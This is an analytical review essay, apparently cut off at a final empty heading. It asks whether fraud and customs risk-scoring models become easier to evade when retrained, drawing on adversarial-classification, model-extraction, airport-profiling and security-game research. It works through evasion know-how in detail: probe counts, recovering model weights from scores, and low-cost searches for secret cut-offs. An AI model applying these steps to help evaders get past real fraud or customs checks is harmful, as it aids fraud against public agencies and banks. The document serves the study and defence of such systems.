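# Do risk-scoring systems become easier to predict and attack as they are tuned on past outcomes?

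## The claim and the systems it concerns

A risk-ranking system is a statistical model that scores cases so that an organisation can use its limited number of checks on the highest-scoring ones. Such systems help banks choose which card payments to hold, customs offices choose which containers to open, tax offices choose which returns to audit, and utilities choose which sensor readings an engineer should look at. The model learns to score cases from historical outcomes, which are the recorded results of earlier cases, such as a confirmed fraud, a find of contraband or an unpaid loan.

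Before such models, staff mostly wrote the selection rules themselves. Insurers traditionally flagged a claim when it triggered one or more expert rules (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*). Over the past few decades, they began to replace or supplement those rules with models. Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a foresight unit of the Canadian government, uses the term "predictive optimization" for decisions about individuals based on predictions from historical data. It says this approach appeals partly because it automates the hard work of writing rules.

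A common argument is that a risk-scoring system tuned on past outcomes becomes easier to beat the longer it runs, because fitting a model to old cases makes its decisions regular and attackers learn the pattern. An attacker here is anyone who wants to get a bad case past the checks, whether a smuggling ring or a shopkeeper who understates income.

### From declaration to retraining

A hypothetical customs office receives 10,000 shipments a week and has the staff to inspect 100 of them, or 1%. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual inspection rate at 1–5% of imports. In this example, 200 of the shipments are fraudulent because the importer has understated their value.

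Each shipment arrives as a declaration. The office turns the declaration into features, the measurable facts that the model works with, such as the importer's identity, the commodity code and the declared price. The model then combines the features into a score. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, every feature carries a weight, the model adds the weights up to a sum *u*, and a fixed function converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as an estimated probability of fraud:

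score = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

In this example, the sum starts at −5. An importer in its first year of trading adds 1.5, a declared price less than half the usual price adds 2.5, and a route through a certain free port adds 1.0. A shipment with all three features has a sum of 0 and a score of 0.50. Removing only the free port lowers the score to 0.27, while removing only the low price lowers it to 0.08. Real models use many more features, but an attacker faces the same kind of arithmetic.

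The office still has to use the scores to decide which shipments to inspect. With a threshold, it inspects every shipment above a fixed score, so the workload rises and falls with traffic. With a top-*k* list, it inspects the *k* highest-scoring shipments, here 100, and the cut-off score varies instead. The hundredth-highest score might be 0.30 this week and 0.25 the next, so whether a shipment is inspected depends partly on what else arrives.

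Few organisations leave the decision to the score alone. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, draw on experience at the travel company Booking.com to describe how an anti-fraud department works. A decision system combines the model's score with rules written by investigators, then lets the transaction through, asks for more verification, blocks it or passes it to a human investigator. Korea's customs service likewise uses both a model that draws on its seizure history and older rule-based analysis, according to Lim (2025), in *The Korea Customs Service's digital innovation and e-commerce*.

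In the customs example, suppose inspectors open the 100 shipments and find 40 frauds. Opening 100 at random would have found about 2, since a random 1% of shipments contains about 1% of the frauds. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows more generally that, under random sampling, the detection rate is a linear function of inspection capacity. Selecting shipments with the model therefore catches about twenty times as many frauds as random selection, but still lets 160 through.

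The last step is retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer outcomes. Kim and colleagues define next week's training data as this week's training data plus the batch that inspectors have just opened. The other 9,900 shipments add nothing because nobody knows what was in them. This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the cases that somebody checked. It also creates a feedback loop, in which the system's choices shape the data that determine its later choices.

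Some systems are missing more outcomes than others. When a bank misses a stolen card, the cardholder usually complains, so the bank learns of the fraud late. Tax and colleagues put the delay for such notices at days to weeks, compared with minutes to days for an investigator's finding. An undervalued shipment that clears customs, by contrast, may never prompt a complaint. Tax and colleagues also note that when a system automatically blocks a payment, nobody ever confirms that it was fraudulent.

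An organisation can narrow the gap through exploration, which means checking some cases that the model does not rank high in order to learn about them. Kim and colleagues report that many customs offices reserve a small random sample for this purpose, and Korean customs slides in the APEC document database list random selection alongside rules and AI. Revelas and colleagues report that insurers investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those at the bottom, so they put no effort into exploration.

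### What counts as critical infrastructure

People often make the argument about "critical infrastructure", a term that some official lists define more narrowly than others. The narrowest relevant list is *Annex III* of the EU AI Act, which lists the uses of AI that the law treats as high-risk. Its entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Public benefits, credit scoring and border control have separate entries, and the credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force, and the law firm Arthur Cox gives the new deadline for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027.

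Even a utility's ranking system can fall outside this entry. In its worked examples, the European Commission counts an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as a safety component. It does not count a system that flags anomalies in power-grid data for a human operator to check, because it considers that system to have no direct safety function. The argument concerns systems with a similar role, which rank cases for a human to check.

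Other lists are much broader. The European Union's separate law on critical entities covers 11 sectors by the European Parliament's count, including banking and public administration. In the United States, a 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy or public health. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists 16 sectors in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, including financial services, transportation, and government services and facilities. Security researchers use the term similarly. For example, *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) counts healthcare and financial services alongside energy and water.

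Broad definitions tend to expand. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and by then included petting zoos and water parks.

The argument about risk-ranking extends the term further, to loan approval, tax audit and benefit screening. A bank or a customs service may well qualify as critical under the American or the second European list. But the statutory test concerns incapacity or destruction, and an attacker who beats a ranking system wants it to keep running. The harm is a steady flow of bad cases through a service that appears to work normally.

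### Predictability and attackability

Two properties of such a system are easily confused. The first is predictability, which is how well an outsider can forecast which cases the system will check. Accuracy is a poor measure of it. If the system inspects 100 of 10,000 shipments, anyone who guesses "no inspection" for all of them will be right 99% of the time. A better measure is how much an outsider can improve on the 1% base rate when picking out the 100 inspected shipments.

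Attackability is how much an attacker can expect to gain against the system for a given cost. If a fraud brings in *G* when it passes and loses *L* when inspectors catch it, if *p* is the chance of a check and *c* the cost of disguising the case, the expected gain is

(1 − p)G − pL − c

Suppose the shipment that scored 0.50 would evade $10,000 in duty, and that getting caught costs $20,000. An importer who knows the weights can see that avoiding the free port would lower the score to 0.27, under this week's cut-off. If the other route costs $1,500 more, the importer gains $8,500 from the attack. If it costs $12,000 more, the attack loses money, even though the importer can predict the system's choice perfectly. Declaring a normal price would also get the shipment through, but then the importer would pay the duty and no longer be committing fraud. A system can be entirely predictable and still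 very expensive to beat if it relies on features that importers can change only at great expense or by giving up the fraud.

Conversely, low predictability alone does not show that a system is secure. If an office inspects 1% of shipments at random, an outsider cannot predict which ones it will inspect. Yet each fraudulent shipment of this kind has an expected gain of 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $20,000, or $9,700, without any disguise or research. The loss on getting caught would have to reach $990,000 before the expected gain fell to zero.

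Attacking a predictable system still takes some work, because the attacker has to find out how it decides. The system may leak, meaning that its visible decisions reveal something about how it works, as when a parcel arrives late and resealed or a card payment fails at the till. Instead of waiting for leaks, an attacker can look for them by probing, which means sending harmless or cheap cases to see how the system reacts. Ten legal consignments sent over different routes might be enough to suggest that shipping through the free port raises the risk score. With enough such observations, the attacker can build a surrogate model, a private approximation of the system, and use it to plan the attack.

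An attack takes one of two forms. Evasion means changing a bad case so that the system passes it, as with the rerouted shipment, and it works even if the model is never retrained. Poisoning means planting cases that will mislead the model when it is retrained. An importer could send clean goods through the free port for months, hoping that inspectors will open them and find nothing, which would lower the weight the retrained model gives that port.

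### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument comes apart into five premises.

1. The system treats similar cases alike.
2. Attackers see some of its decisions.
3. Attackers can cheaply change the features that matter.
4. Tuning on past catches narrows the system's attention to patterns it already covers.
5. Attackers therefore succeed more often over time.

A deterministic model almost automatically satisfies the first premise, because it gives equal scores to cases with equal features. Random checks, human overrides and a moving cut-off make the premise hold less strictly. The second premise holds better in some settings than in others. A fraudster whose card is declined learns the result in seconds, while a taxpayer may wait years for an audit that might have had some other cause.

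The third premise is short but important. Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, says a live model is open to attack when users control some of the features and have an incentive to manipulate the result. He expects attackers to find useful values by trial and error and to weigh the benefit against the cost. Tax and colleagues add that fraudsters can influence the features only through what they do on the platform, which limits the changes they can make. For example, a fraudster can create a new e-mail address in a minute but can't fabricate five years of ordinary purchases.

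Practitioners disagree about the fourth premise. Kim and colleagues argue that a detection algorithm fitted closely to past logs "will inevitably degrade over time", and they warn of confirmation bias, in which a model keeps returning to the cases it already recognises. Policy Horizons Canada says more broadly that a model trained on past data cannot account for variables that emerge later. Almeida takes the opposite view, calling frequent retraining the only sustainable defence because each exploit becomes training data for the next version of the model.

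The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because outcomes are recorded for only some cases, a problem known as selective labels. Retraining can counter an exploit only if the records show it as a bad outcome. A fraudulent loan is recorded as one once the borrower stops paying, but the rerouted shipment is recorded as one only if somebody happens to open it. Otherwise, the retrained model has no data that would lead it to flag the new route.

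The fifth premise is really the conclusion, and it makes an assumption about speed. Attackers may learn every week and still fall behind if the defender learns faster, or if retraining changes the rule before they can profit from what they have learned. Goodhart's law, a well-known related idea, holds that a measure loses its value once people start to act on it, but this general tendency does not determine whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage in a particular case.

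### Three readings of the claim

People accept different versions of the argument. The most modest, the fixed-rule reading, is that outsiders can learn any rule that does not change. It needs only the first three premises and does not depend on historical outcomes, so it applies equally to a customs officer's checklist from 1985.

On the more specific tuning reading, fitting a system to past outcomes makes it more learnable than it was before, or than it would have been without the fitting. This reading depends on the fourth premise, and the right comparison is between two versions of one system. Tuning could plausibly make a system more or less learnable. It may concentrate checks on fewer patterns, which makes the checks easier for an outsider to forecast, but each retraining also makes some of the outsider's earlier observations obsolete.

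Another long-standing reading of the claim is comparative: a learned system is worse than human judgement, hand-written rules or random selection. In *Profiling*, Schneier (2005) called computerised profiles "more brittle" than an experienced officer's suspicion because computers cannot adapt as people do. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued in *Carnival Booth* that profile-based passenger screening at airports is less secure than random searches.

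This reading is a much stronger claim than the others, since a learned system can be predictable and deteriorating and still outperform the alternatives. In the customs example, attackers would have to hide 38 of the 40 frauds that the model finds before it did as badly as random inspection. The result also depends on which alternative is used for comparison. Hand-written rules share the weakness that the fixed-rule reading describes, while random selection has no pattern to learn but catches only 2 frauds, compared with the 40 that the model initially catches.

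### Decline without an attacker

Suppose that a year later the same office opens 100 shipments a week and finds 25 frauds instead of 40. One explanation, in line with the argument, is that importers have learned the rule. The main rival explanation is drift, meaning any change over time in the link between a case's features and its outcome, whether or not an attacker caused it. For example, a new trade agreement may have sent honest first-year importers through the free port, so that use of the port no longer helps much in predicting fraud.

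Tax and colleagues separate adversarial drift, which fraudsters cause in order to beat the system, from natural drift, which has causes outside the system, such as seasonal patterns, the COVID-19 pandemic and changes to the shopping platform. They also describe a source of drift in systems with several stages. If a company improves the model that screens logins, that model catches some fraudsters earlier, and the later payment model scores a different population even though no fraudster has changed tactics.

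A fall in the number of frauds caught can be good news. If inspections have deterred half the undervaluers, there are fewer frauds to find, and the office's records will show much the same decline as if all the undervaluers had learned to evade detection.

A drop in the catch rate doesn't by itself show which of these explanations applies, but two clues can help. Adversarial drift tends to be gradual, in the experience of Tax and colleagues, as fraudsters repeat what works and drop what fails, whereas platform changes tend to produce sudden jumps. An attacker's influence should also show up mainly in the features that attackers can readily change. Neither clue is decisive, and Tax and colleagues concede that the field has limited insight into how fraudsters adapt. Selective labels make the diagnosis harder still, because checks go to the riskiest cases. Drift far from the labelled cases can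 go unnoticed, as *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) notes, citing earlier work.

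## Models of an attacker who learns a fixed rule

Computer scientists have worked out how much probing an outsider needs for several kinds of fixed rule. Their usual test case is the spam filter, because anyone can open an e-mail account, send messages to it and see which ones arrive.

### When the attacker already knows the rule

An early model, in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), assumes that the attacker has full knowledge and so doesn't need to learn the rule. It treats detection as a game between a classifier, which labels cases as good or bad, and an attacker, who can alter the bad ones. The model assigns a cost to each alteration and a value to each bad case that gets through. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of alterations that brings a case under the threshold, and gives up if that set costs more than the case is worth. The importer makes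 the same calculation when deciding whether to avoid the free port.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,893 e-mails, of which 481 were spam. Their filter used naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from individual words much as logistic regression adds up weights. It missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408. They then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's best strategy by checking whether each innocent-looking message could be an altered version of more obvious spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms.

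Attackers who know a rule completely can make it useless, but a defender who knows the attackers' costs and methods equally well can recover most of the loss. Dalvi and colleagues concede that the two sides are unlikely to know each other this well in practice.

### A cut-off in ten answers

An attacker who does not know the rule has to find it by probing. Suppose a system flags every case whose value on a scale from 0 to 1,024 reaches a secret cut-off, a whole number from 1 to 1,024. The attacker sends a harmless case with a value of 512. If it passes, the cut-off is above 512, and if the system flags it, the cut-off is 512 or lower. Either result rules out half the possibilities, and the attacker next probes the middle of the remaining range. If the cut-off is 700, the attacker tries 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. After these ten probes only 700 is left, because halving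 1,024 possibilities ten times leaves one.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give the general formula. If the attacker starts with a range of width *G* and wants to narrow it to a width of *η*, the search takes

log₂(*G* / *η*)

steps, rounded up, and no other method does better in the worst case. Making the scale a thousand times finer would add only about ten probes.

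Real systems use many features. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examines how many probes an attacker needs to get a message past such a filter with little change to it. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then changes the blocked message one feature at a time to match the other. The change that gets the message through reveals a feature that matters. Searches like the one above then measure the weight of every other feature against it. For a rule that adds up weighted features, each of which can take any numerical value, the number of probes grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. At roughly ten probes per feature, a rule with 20 features would take about 200.

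Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a fast general method for it. But an attacker can evade the rule without answering that question. If every change counts equally, their algorithm finds an evasion that uses at most twice as many changes as necessary, with a polynomial number of probes.

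Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of probes ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the attacker could try. In more than half the runs, the algorithm changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. But in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because the attacker found no single feature that changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek add that an attacker who knows the field could need far fewer probes. A spammer can easily send 9,000 test messages, but few importers could send that many test containers.

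Nelson and colleagues extended the analysis to rules with curved boundaries and showed that an attacker can find an evasion that changes the original case only a little, without reconstructing the rule. They also found that probing can become impractical when the flagged region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, and the size of a change is its straight-line distance from the original case. The difficulty then depends a good deal on how close the attacker must get to the smallest change that evades the rule. With 20 features, their formula implies that an attacker who wants to come within 10% of that smallest change may need at least 7 million probes. For an attacker who will accept a change twice as large as the smallest, the formula gives a minimum of only 14, although an actual search could take more.

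### Copying the model

Instead of searching for one evasion, an attacker can build a surrogate model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how easy this is when a system reveals its scores. In logistic regression, anyone who sees a score *s* can recover the sum behind it:

*u* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

Each answer then becomes a simple equation in the unknown weights. A model with *d* features has *d* weights and a starting value, so *d* + 1 well-chosen cases are enough to find them all. The customs example has three features, so four shipments would be enough. An ordinary shipment with a score of 0.0067 gives the starting value of −5. A shipment that differs only in coming from a first-year importer scores 0.029, which gives a sum of −3.5, so that feature must have a weight of 1.5.

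Tramèr and colleagues attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts on commercial prediction services. They copied a model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

Risk-ranking systems rarely publish scores, so the results for yes-or-no answers matter more here. With only those answers, copying a simple weighted model took about 2,050 queries on average, about fifty times as many as with scores. Another method needs fewer queries. The attacker fits a rough copy, queries the original on the cases where the copy is least certain, and refits the copy on the answers. This took 827 queries on average to match more than 99% of the original's decisions. Copying neural networks to a similar match took about 108,000 queries, which would have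 cost about $54 at the lowest price Google then allowed for such a service, $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

These attackers were querying services that sell predictions to anyone and accept almost any input. Customs offices don't sell predictions, so laboratory attacks on fraud models give a better idea of how well the method would work against them. The count of 827 is still a useful order of magnitude for what a patient attacker needs if the answers are clear and cheap.

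### Noise, delay and the price of a probe

The answers are often unclear or hard to get. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong, perhaps because a reviewer overrode the system or a random check picked a case that the model had cleared. The ten-probe search now finds the cut-off only 35% of the time, since all ten answers have to be right. Sending each probe five times and using the majority answer raises the success rate to 92%, but takes 50 probes. If four answers in ten are wrong, the same success rate takes nearly 1,400 probes. Noise increases the number of probes needed, but it prevents learning only when the answers no longer depend on the rule at all.

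Delayed answers slow the attacker because each probe depends on the answer to the previous one. Ten probes using card payments might take a few minutes, but if every answer takes three weeks, ten answers take about seven months. The attacker can save time by sending more probes at once. A first round of 31 evenly spaced probes narrows the range to 32 values, and a second round of 31 finds the cut-off, for a total of 62 probes in six weeks. With a top-*k* list, the cut-off also moves from week to week, so answers from different weeks reflect slightly different rules. The attacker then has to leave a safety margin, which requires more disguise.

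What an attacker loses by probing a system usually depends on the result. A payment that goes through costs a small fee, but the attacker may lose the card if the payment is declined. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers have been wrong to count all queries equally. They found that existing attacks trigger a large number of flags, and they designed new ones that trigger 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer, though some of these need many more queries in total.

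The same trade-off appears on the 1,024-point scale if a probe costs $20 when it passes and $2,000 when the system flags it. The ten-probe search triggers five flags on average and costs about $10,100. A more cautious attacker starts at the safe end and climbs in steps of 45, 44, 43 and so on until the first flag, then returns to the last value that passed and climbs one point at a time. This takes up to 45 probes but triggers at most two flags, so it costs at most $4,860. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) applies the same idea to attacks on image classifiers. It replaces ordinary binary search with a more conservative version and favours low-cost queries elsewhere, which lowers the total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

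Even the careful attacks would probably be noticed. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that they still trigger a few hundred flags, which is plenty to alert a defender who also uses rate limits, block lists and human reviewers. But an attacker has to pay only once to learn the rule. If the importer who spent $4,860 then sends 100 fraudulent shipments under the same rule, the search adds less than $50 to the cost of each.

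### Carnival Booth

Chakrabarti and Strauss describe an attack on airport profiling that they call "Carnival Booth". It needs far fewer probes than any of these attacks, because the attackers only change who carries out the plan. The attack is aimed at the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which American airports had used since 1999 to choose passengers for extra scrutiny. The profile was secret, but passengers could tell they had been chosen when an officer searched their bags. A terrorist cell could therefore send members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, until it found one whom the system consistently failed to select, and then give that member the weapon.

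In their main example, Chakrabarti and Strauss compare two airports that can each search 8% of passengers thoroughly. One picks all 8% at random. The other picks 6% by profile and 2% at random. They assume, by their own account arbitrarily, that a thorough search stops an armed attacker 75% of the time and the ordinary checkpoint 25% of the time. At the random airport, the chance of stopping an attacker is

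0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%

At the profiling airport, an attacker whom the profile will certainly ignore faces only the random searches:

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26%

The profile does better than random selection only if it picks out the attacker more than 6% of the time.

No finite number of probes can make an attacker certain of avoiding a flag, because CAPS flagged the highest scores on each flight, so the result depended on the other passengers. Chakrabarti and Strauss ran a simulation to see how many uneventful flights a cell would need. The real distribution of scores was secret, so they tried several, representing profiles that separated terrorists from other travellers moderately to very well. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each distribution and each number of probes. Whatever the quality of the profile, the results were similar. If the cell waited for a member who had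 passed four times without a flag, an airport that used profiling did worse than one that searched at random. After six such flights, the profile didn't help at all.

A simpler case shows how an attacker gains by learning that they don't fit the profile. Suppose an airport can search 8 out of 100 travellers. It always searches the 3 who fit a fixed profile and picks the other 5 at random from the remaining 97. Anyone who has passed unsearched once knows they are not among the 3, so their chance of being searched next time is 5/97, or about 5.2%. If the airport chose all 8 at random, everyone's chance would be 8%, no matter how often they had flown.

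The profile still works against attackers who don't probe. If 40% of them fit it, the group's average chance of being searched is 43%, and more than 92% of all attackers would have to probe successfully before the overall chance fell below 8%. For an airport, a single well-prepared cell may be the only attacker that matters, but a customs office faces many importers of varying skill, and most of them would have to learn the rule before the office would do better without it.

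The model also relies on a stable profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss presumed that CAPS kept the same profile for long periods, because the Department of Justice reviewed it only periodically.

### When probing puts attackers off

In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) replied that an attacker who probes the system may also learn that an attack is less likely to succeed. In their model, the attacker goes ahead only if the chance of success is high enough, and this deterrence threshold changes the result.

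In their example, a lone attacker will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25%. The ordinary checkpoint detects the weapon 20% of the time and the thorough search 85% of the time, and there is a 60% chance that the profile will send this person to the thorough search. Without probing, the chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so the attack goes ahead. If the attacker takes a test flight first, there is a 60% chance of a thorough search, in which case the attacker learns that a real attempt would succeed only 15% of the time and gives up. The other 40% of the time, the attacker learns that a real attempt would face only the ordinary checkpoint, and attacks with an 80% chance of success. The test flight therefore lowers the chance of a successful attack to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

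The result in this example depends on how many people the attacker can use. If the other numbers stay the same but there are two potential attackers, whom the system classifies independently, the chance that at least one passes the test flight is 64%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51%, which is higher than without probing. Martonosi and Barnett reply that independence may be unrealistic, since intelligence services can connect the members of a group, and that no group has unlimited members. An importer who can register new companies at will is closer to Chakrabarti and Strauss's cell, while a shopkeeper with one tax number is closer to the lone attacker.

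Ordinary fraud has a deterrence threshold too. If a fraudster gains $10,000 by succeeding and loses $20,000 by being caught, the fraud stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes one in three. An importer who learns from a few test shipments that the office always opens their containers has a good reason to stop.

Martonosi and Barnett also criticise the supporters of profiling for saying little about how well the searches themselves work. If few passengers are searched at random, the chance of stopping an attacker is approximately

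*Q* = *p*₁ + *C*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

where *p*₁ is the detection rate at the ordinary checkpoint, *p*₂ the rate in the thorough search and *C* the chance that the profile picks the attacker. Their rough guesses are 20%, 50% and 50%, which make *Q* 35%. Raising it to 40% would take an improvement of 5 percentage points in screening for everyone, or one of about 17 points in the profile alone. If the two kinds of search are equally good, the profile makes no difference at all. Chakrabarti and Strauss had already recommended better screening at the ordinary checkpoint: in their model with random selection, raising its detection rate from 25% to 40% lifts the overall rate from 29% to 43%, far more than the 3 points between their two airports.

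### How steeply checks should follow risk

The choice is wider than between a strict profile and pure chance, because an organisation can also check risky cases more often without checking them always. In 2009, Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, worked out how much more often. He assumes that exactly one person in a population is the offender, that person *i* is the offender with a known probability *pᵢ*, and that each check picks person *i* with probability *qᵢ*, even if officers have checked that person before. If the offender is person *i*, finding them takes 1/*qᵢ* checks on average. Overall, the average is

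Σ *pᵢ* / *qᵢ*

This sum is smallest when each *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*. Someone who is 100 times as risky as another person should therefore face 10 times as many checks. If checks are directly proportional to risk, officers keep stopping the same innocent people, and the average is no better than with purely random checks.

Suppose that there are 1,000 travellers and that each of 10 is 100 times as likely to be the offender as any of the other 990. The average number of checks is then:

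| How officers choose whom to check | Average checks needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone equally, repeats possible | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk, repeats possible | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk, repeats possible | 597 |
| From highest to lowest risk, no repeats | 254 |

The last row matters most for risk-ranking systems. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (*Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, 2013) show that the square-root rule is best only if officers can't work down an ordered list and may pick the same person again. If officers can rank the cases, as a customs office can with a week's declarations, checking the highest-risk cases first finds the offender soonest. Hoogstrate and Klaassen call Press's models mathematically sloppy, and note that when the number of checks is limited, it makes more sense to minimise the chance of missing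 the offender than the average length of the search.

In an AFP report that the newspaper Dawn carried in 2010, Press said that any profiling "quickly becomes less effective than random sampling", and he doubted that anyone could make a square-root system work in practice. His formula doesn't support such a broad claim about profiling, because mild profiling beats random checks in it. It also doesn't include an attacker who learns, since the probabilities stay the same whatever the officers do.

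### Security games

Security games include an attacker who learns the defender's rule. The defender has too few guards or inspectors to cover every target, so they choose a probability of covering each one, which is called a mixed strategy. The attacker sees these probabilities and then picks a target. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) explains that someone who watches the patrols for long enough can work out how often each place has a guard, but must plan the attack before the defender draws that day's schedule. A game in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game.

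In a simple example, a port has two lanes and one inspection team. The team can cover one lane a day and catches every smuggler who uses that lane. A smuggler earns $9,000 for getting a load through lane A and $3,000 for lane B, but loses $3,000 if caught. Smugglers know how often the team is in each lane.

| Team's schedule | Expected gain in lane A | Expected gain in lane B | Smuggler's best result |
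|---|---|---|---|
| Always lane A | −$3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Each lane half the time | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Lane A two days in three | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If a team always watches lane A, the more valuable lane, smugglers will use lane B. An even split leaves lane A too exposed. The best schedule watches lane A more often, but only enough to make both lanes equally attractive to smugglers, because watching it any more would make lane B the better choice. Smugglers do worse against this schedule than against either of the others, even if they know the exact odds of each lane being watched.

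In these games, "risk" means what an attacker would gain at each target, whereas a model fitted to past outcomes estimates where earlier checks found bad cases. The two can diverge once attackers start to move. The same reasoning explains the Carnival Booth result. If a cell can use any member equally well, all travellers are equally valuable to it, and the defender does best by checking them all at the same rate. The harder it is for an attacker to switch to a less suspicious person, route or company, the more the defender gains by weighting checks towards the suspicious ones.

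The theory assumes that the attacker watches the defender's actions over time before moving. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) calls this crucial, because otherwise the defender's commitment has no influence on what the attacker does. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in many security games, the best strategy to commit to is also a best response when the two sides choose at the same time, so the defender need not know whether anyone is watching. The proof assumes that a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, a condition that *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes as minor. Some agencies have used this theory to build real schedules.

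### Fixed rules and the three readings

These models support the fixed-rule reading if probing the rule is practical. Outsiders can learn a simple, stable rule with tens to thousands of probes when answers are quick, clear and easy to get. Slow answers, penalties for flagged cases and features that are hard to change can make the same rule impractical to learn.

These models only partly support the claim that a fixed profile does worse than random selection. It does worse against attackers who can probe freely and send someone else in their place, but it can do better against attackers who don't probe or who have no substitute. In a security game, the best schedule usually follows neither a strict ranking nor pure chance.

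These studies barely address whether tuning a system on past outcomes makes it easier to predict and attack. Nelson and colleagues state that the learning method and the training data are irrelevant because the attack is against a fixed classifier. Lowd and Meek end by asking whether knowledge of today's filter would help against a frequently retrained one, but don't answer the question.

Dalvi and colleagues come closest to an answer in a short experiment where the spammer and the filter take turns adapting. The spammer adds words that the filter treats as innocent. These words then appear in so much spam that the updated filter treats them as suspicious. The spammer stops using them, and after the next update the filter treats them as innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, with no steady decline.

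## Models of retraining on a system's own results

Two old ideas from economics suggest why a rule fitted to past outcomes might stop working. School admissions can illustrate the first, Goodhart's law. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that the number of books in a home is correlated with a child's success at school. But if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads, and the number would no longer be much use for predicting success. The second idea is the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas set out in 1976. A relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In the customs example, the free port was associated with fraud in the years when the office did not use it to choose which shipments to inspect. Once the office starts doing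 so, the link may weaken.

Neither idea predicts how far the link will weaken or whether retraining will restore it. The fourth premise of the argument is that tuning itself makes things worse. Testing this premise requires models in which both the rule and the people it applies to change.

### How people respond to a published rule

Hardt and colleagues start with a single round. A rule-maker publishes a rule *f* that gives each case +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). A person whose true features are *x* can then present different features *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The person's best response is

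Δ(*x*) = argmax over *y* of [ *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*) ]

which means the *y* that makes the difference in brackets as large as possible. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected person changes features only if the cheapest acceptable version costs less than 2. Everyone else stays put.

According to *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), people just short of a cut-off score move exactly to it, and those further away do not move. If real attackers behaved this way, an office could look for a cluster of cases just on the safe side of the cut-off and a gap on the other side.

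A rule-maker who knows what it costs people to lower their scores can allow for this when setting a cut-off. Suppose an office wants to inspect every importer with a risk score of 60 or more, but importers can lower their scores for $500 a point and will pay up to $10,000 to avoid inspection, enough to lower a score by 20 points. If the office sets the cut-off at 60, importers with original scores below 80 can avoid inspection. If it sets the cut-off at 40, only those with original scores below 60 will find it worthwhile to do so, as the office intended. However, honest importers who score between 40 and 60 then have to pay for changes or undergo an inspection.

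Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible result against people who respond in this way. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best result is NP-hard. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong and the spammers gamed it only a little.

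The model assumes that people know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) treats the case where the rule is secret and people respond to their own estimate of it. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy an unreliable defence, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the outcomes. In both cases the rule-maker chooses a rule only once, whereas modelling retraining requires many rounds.

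### Where repeated retraining settles

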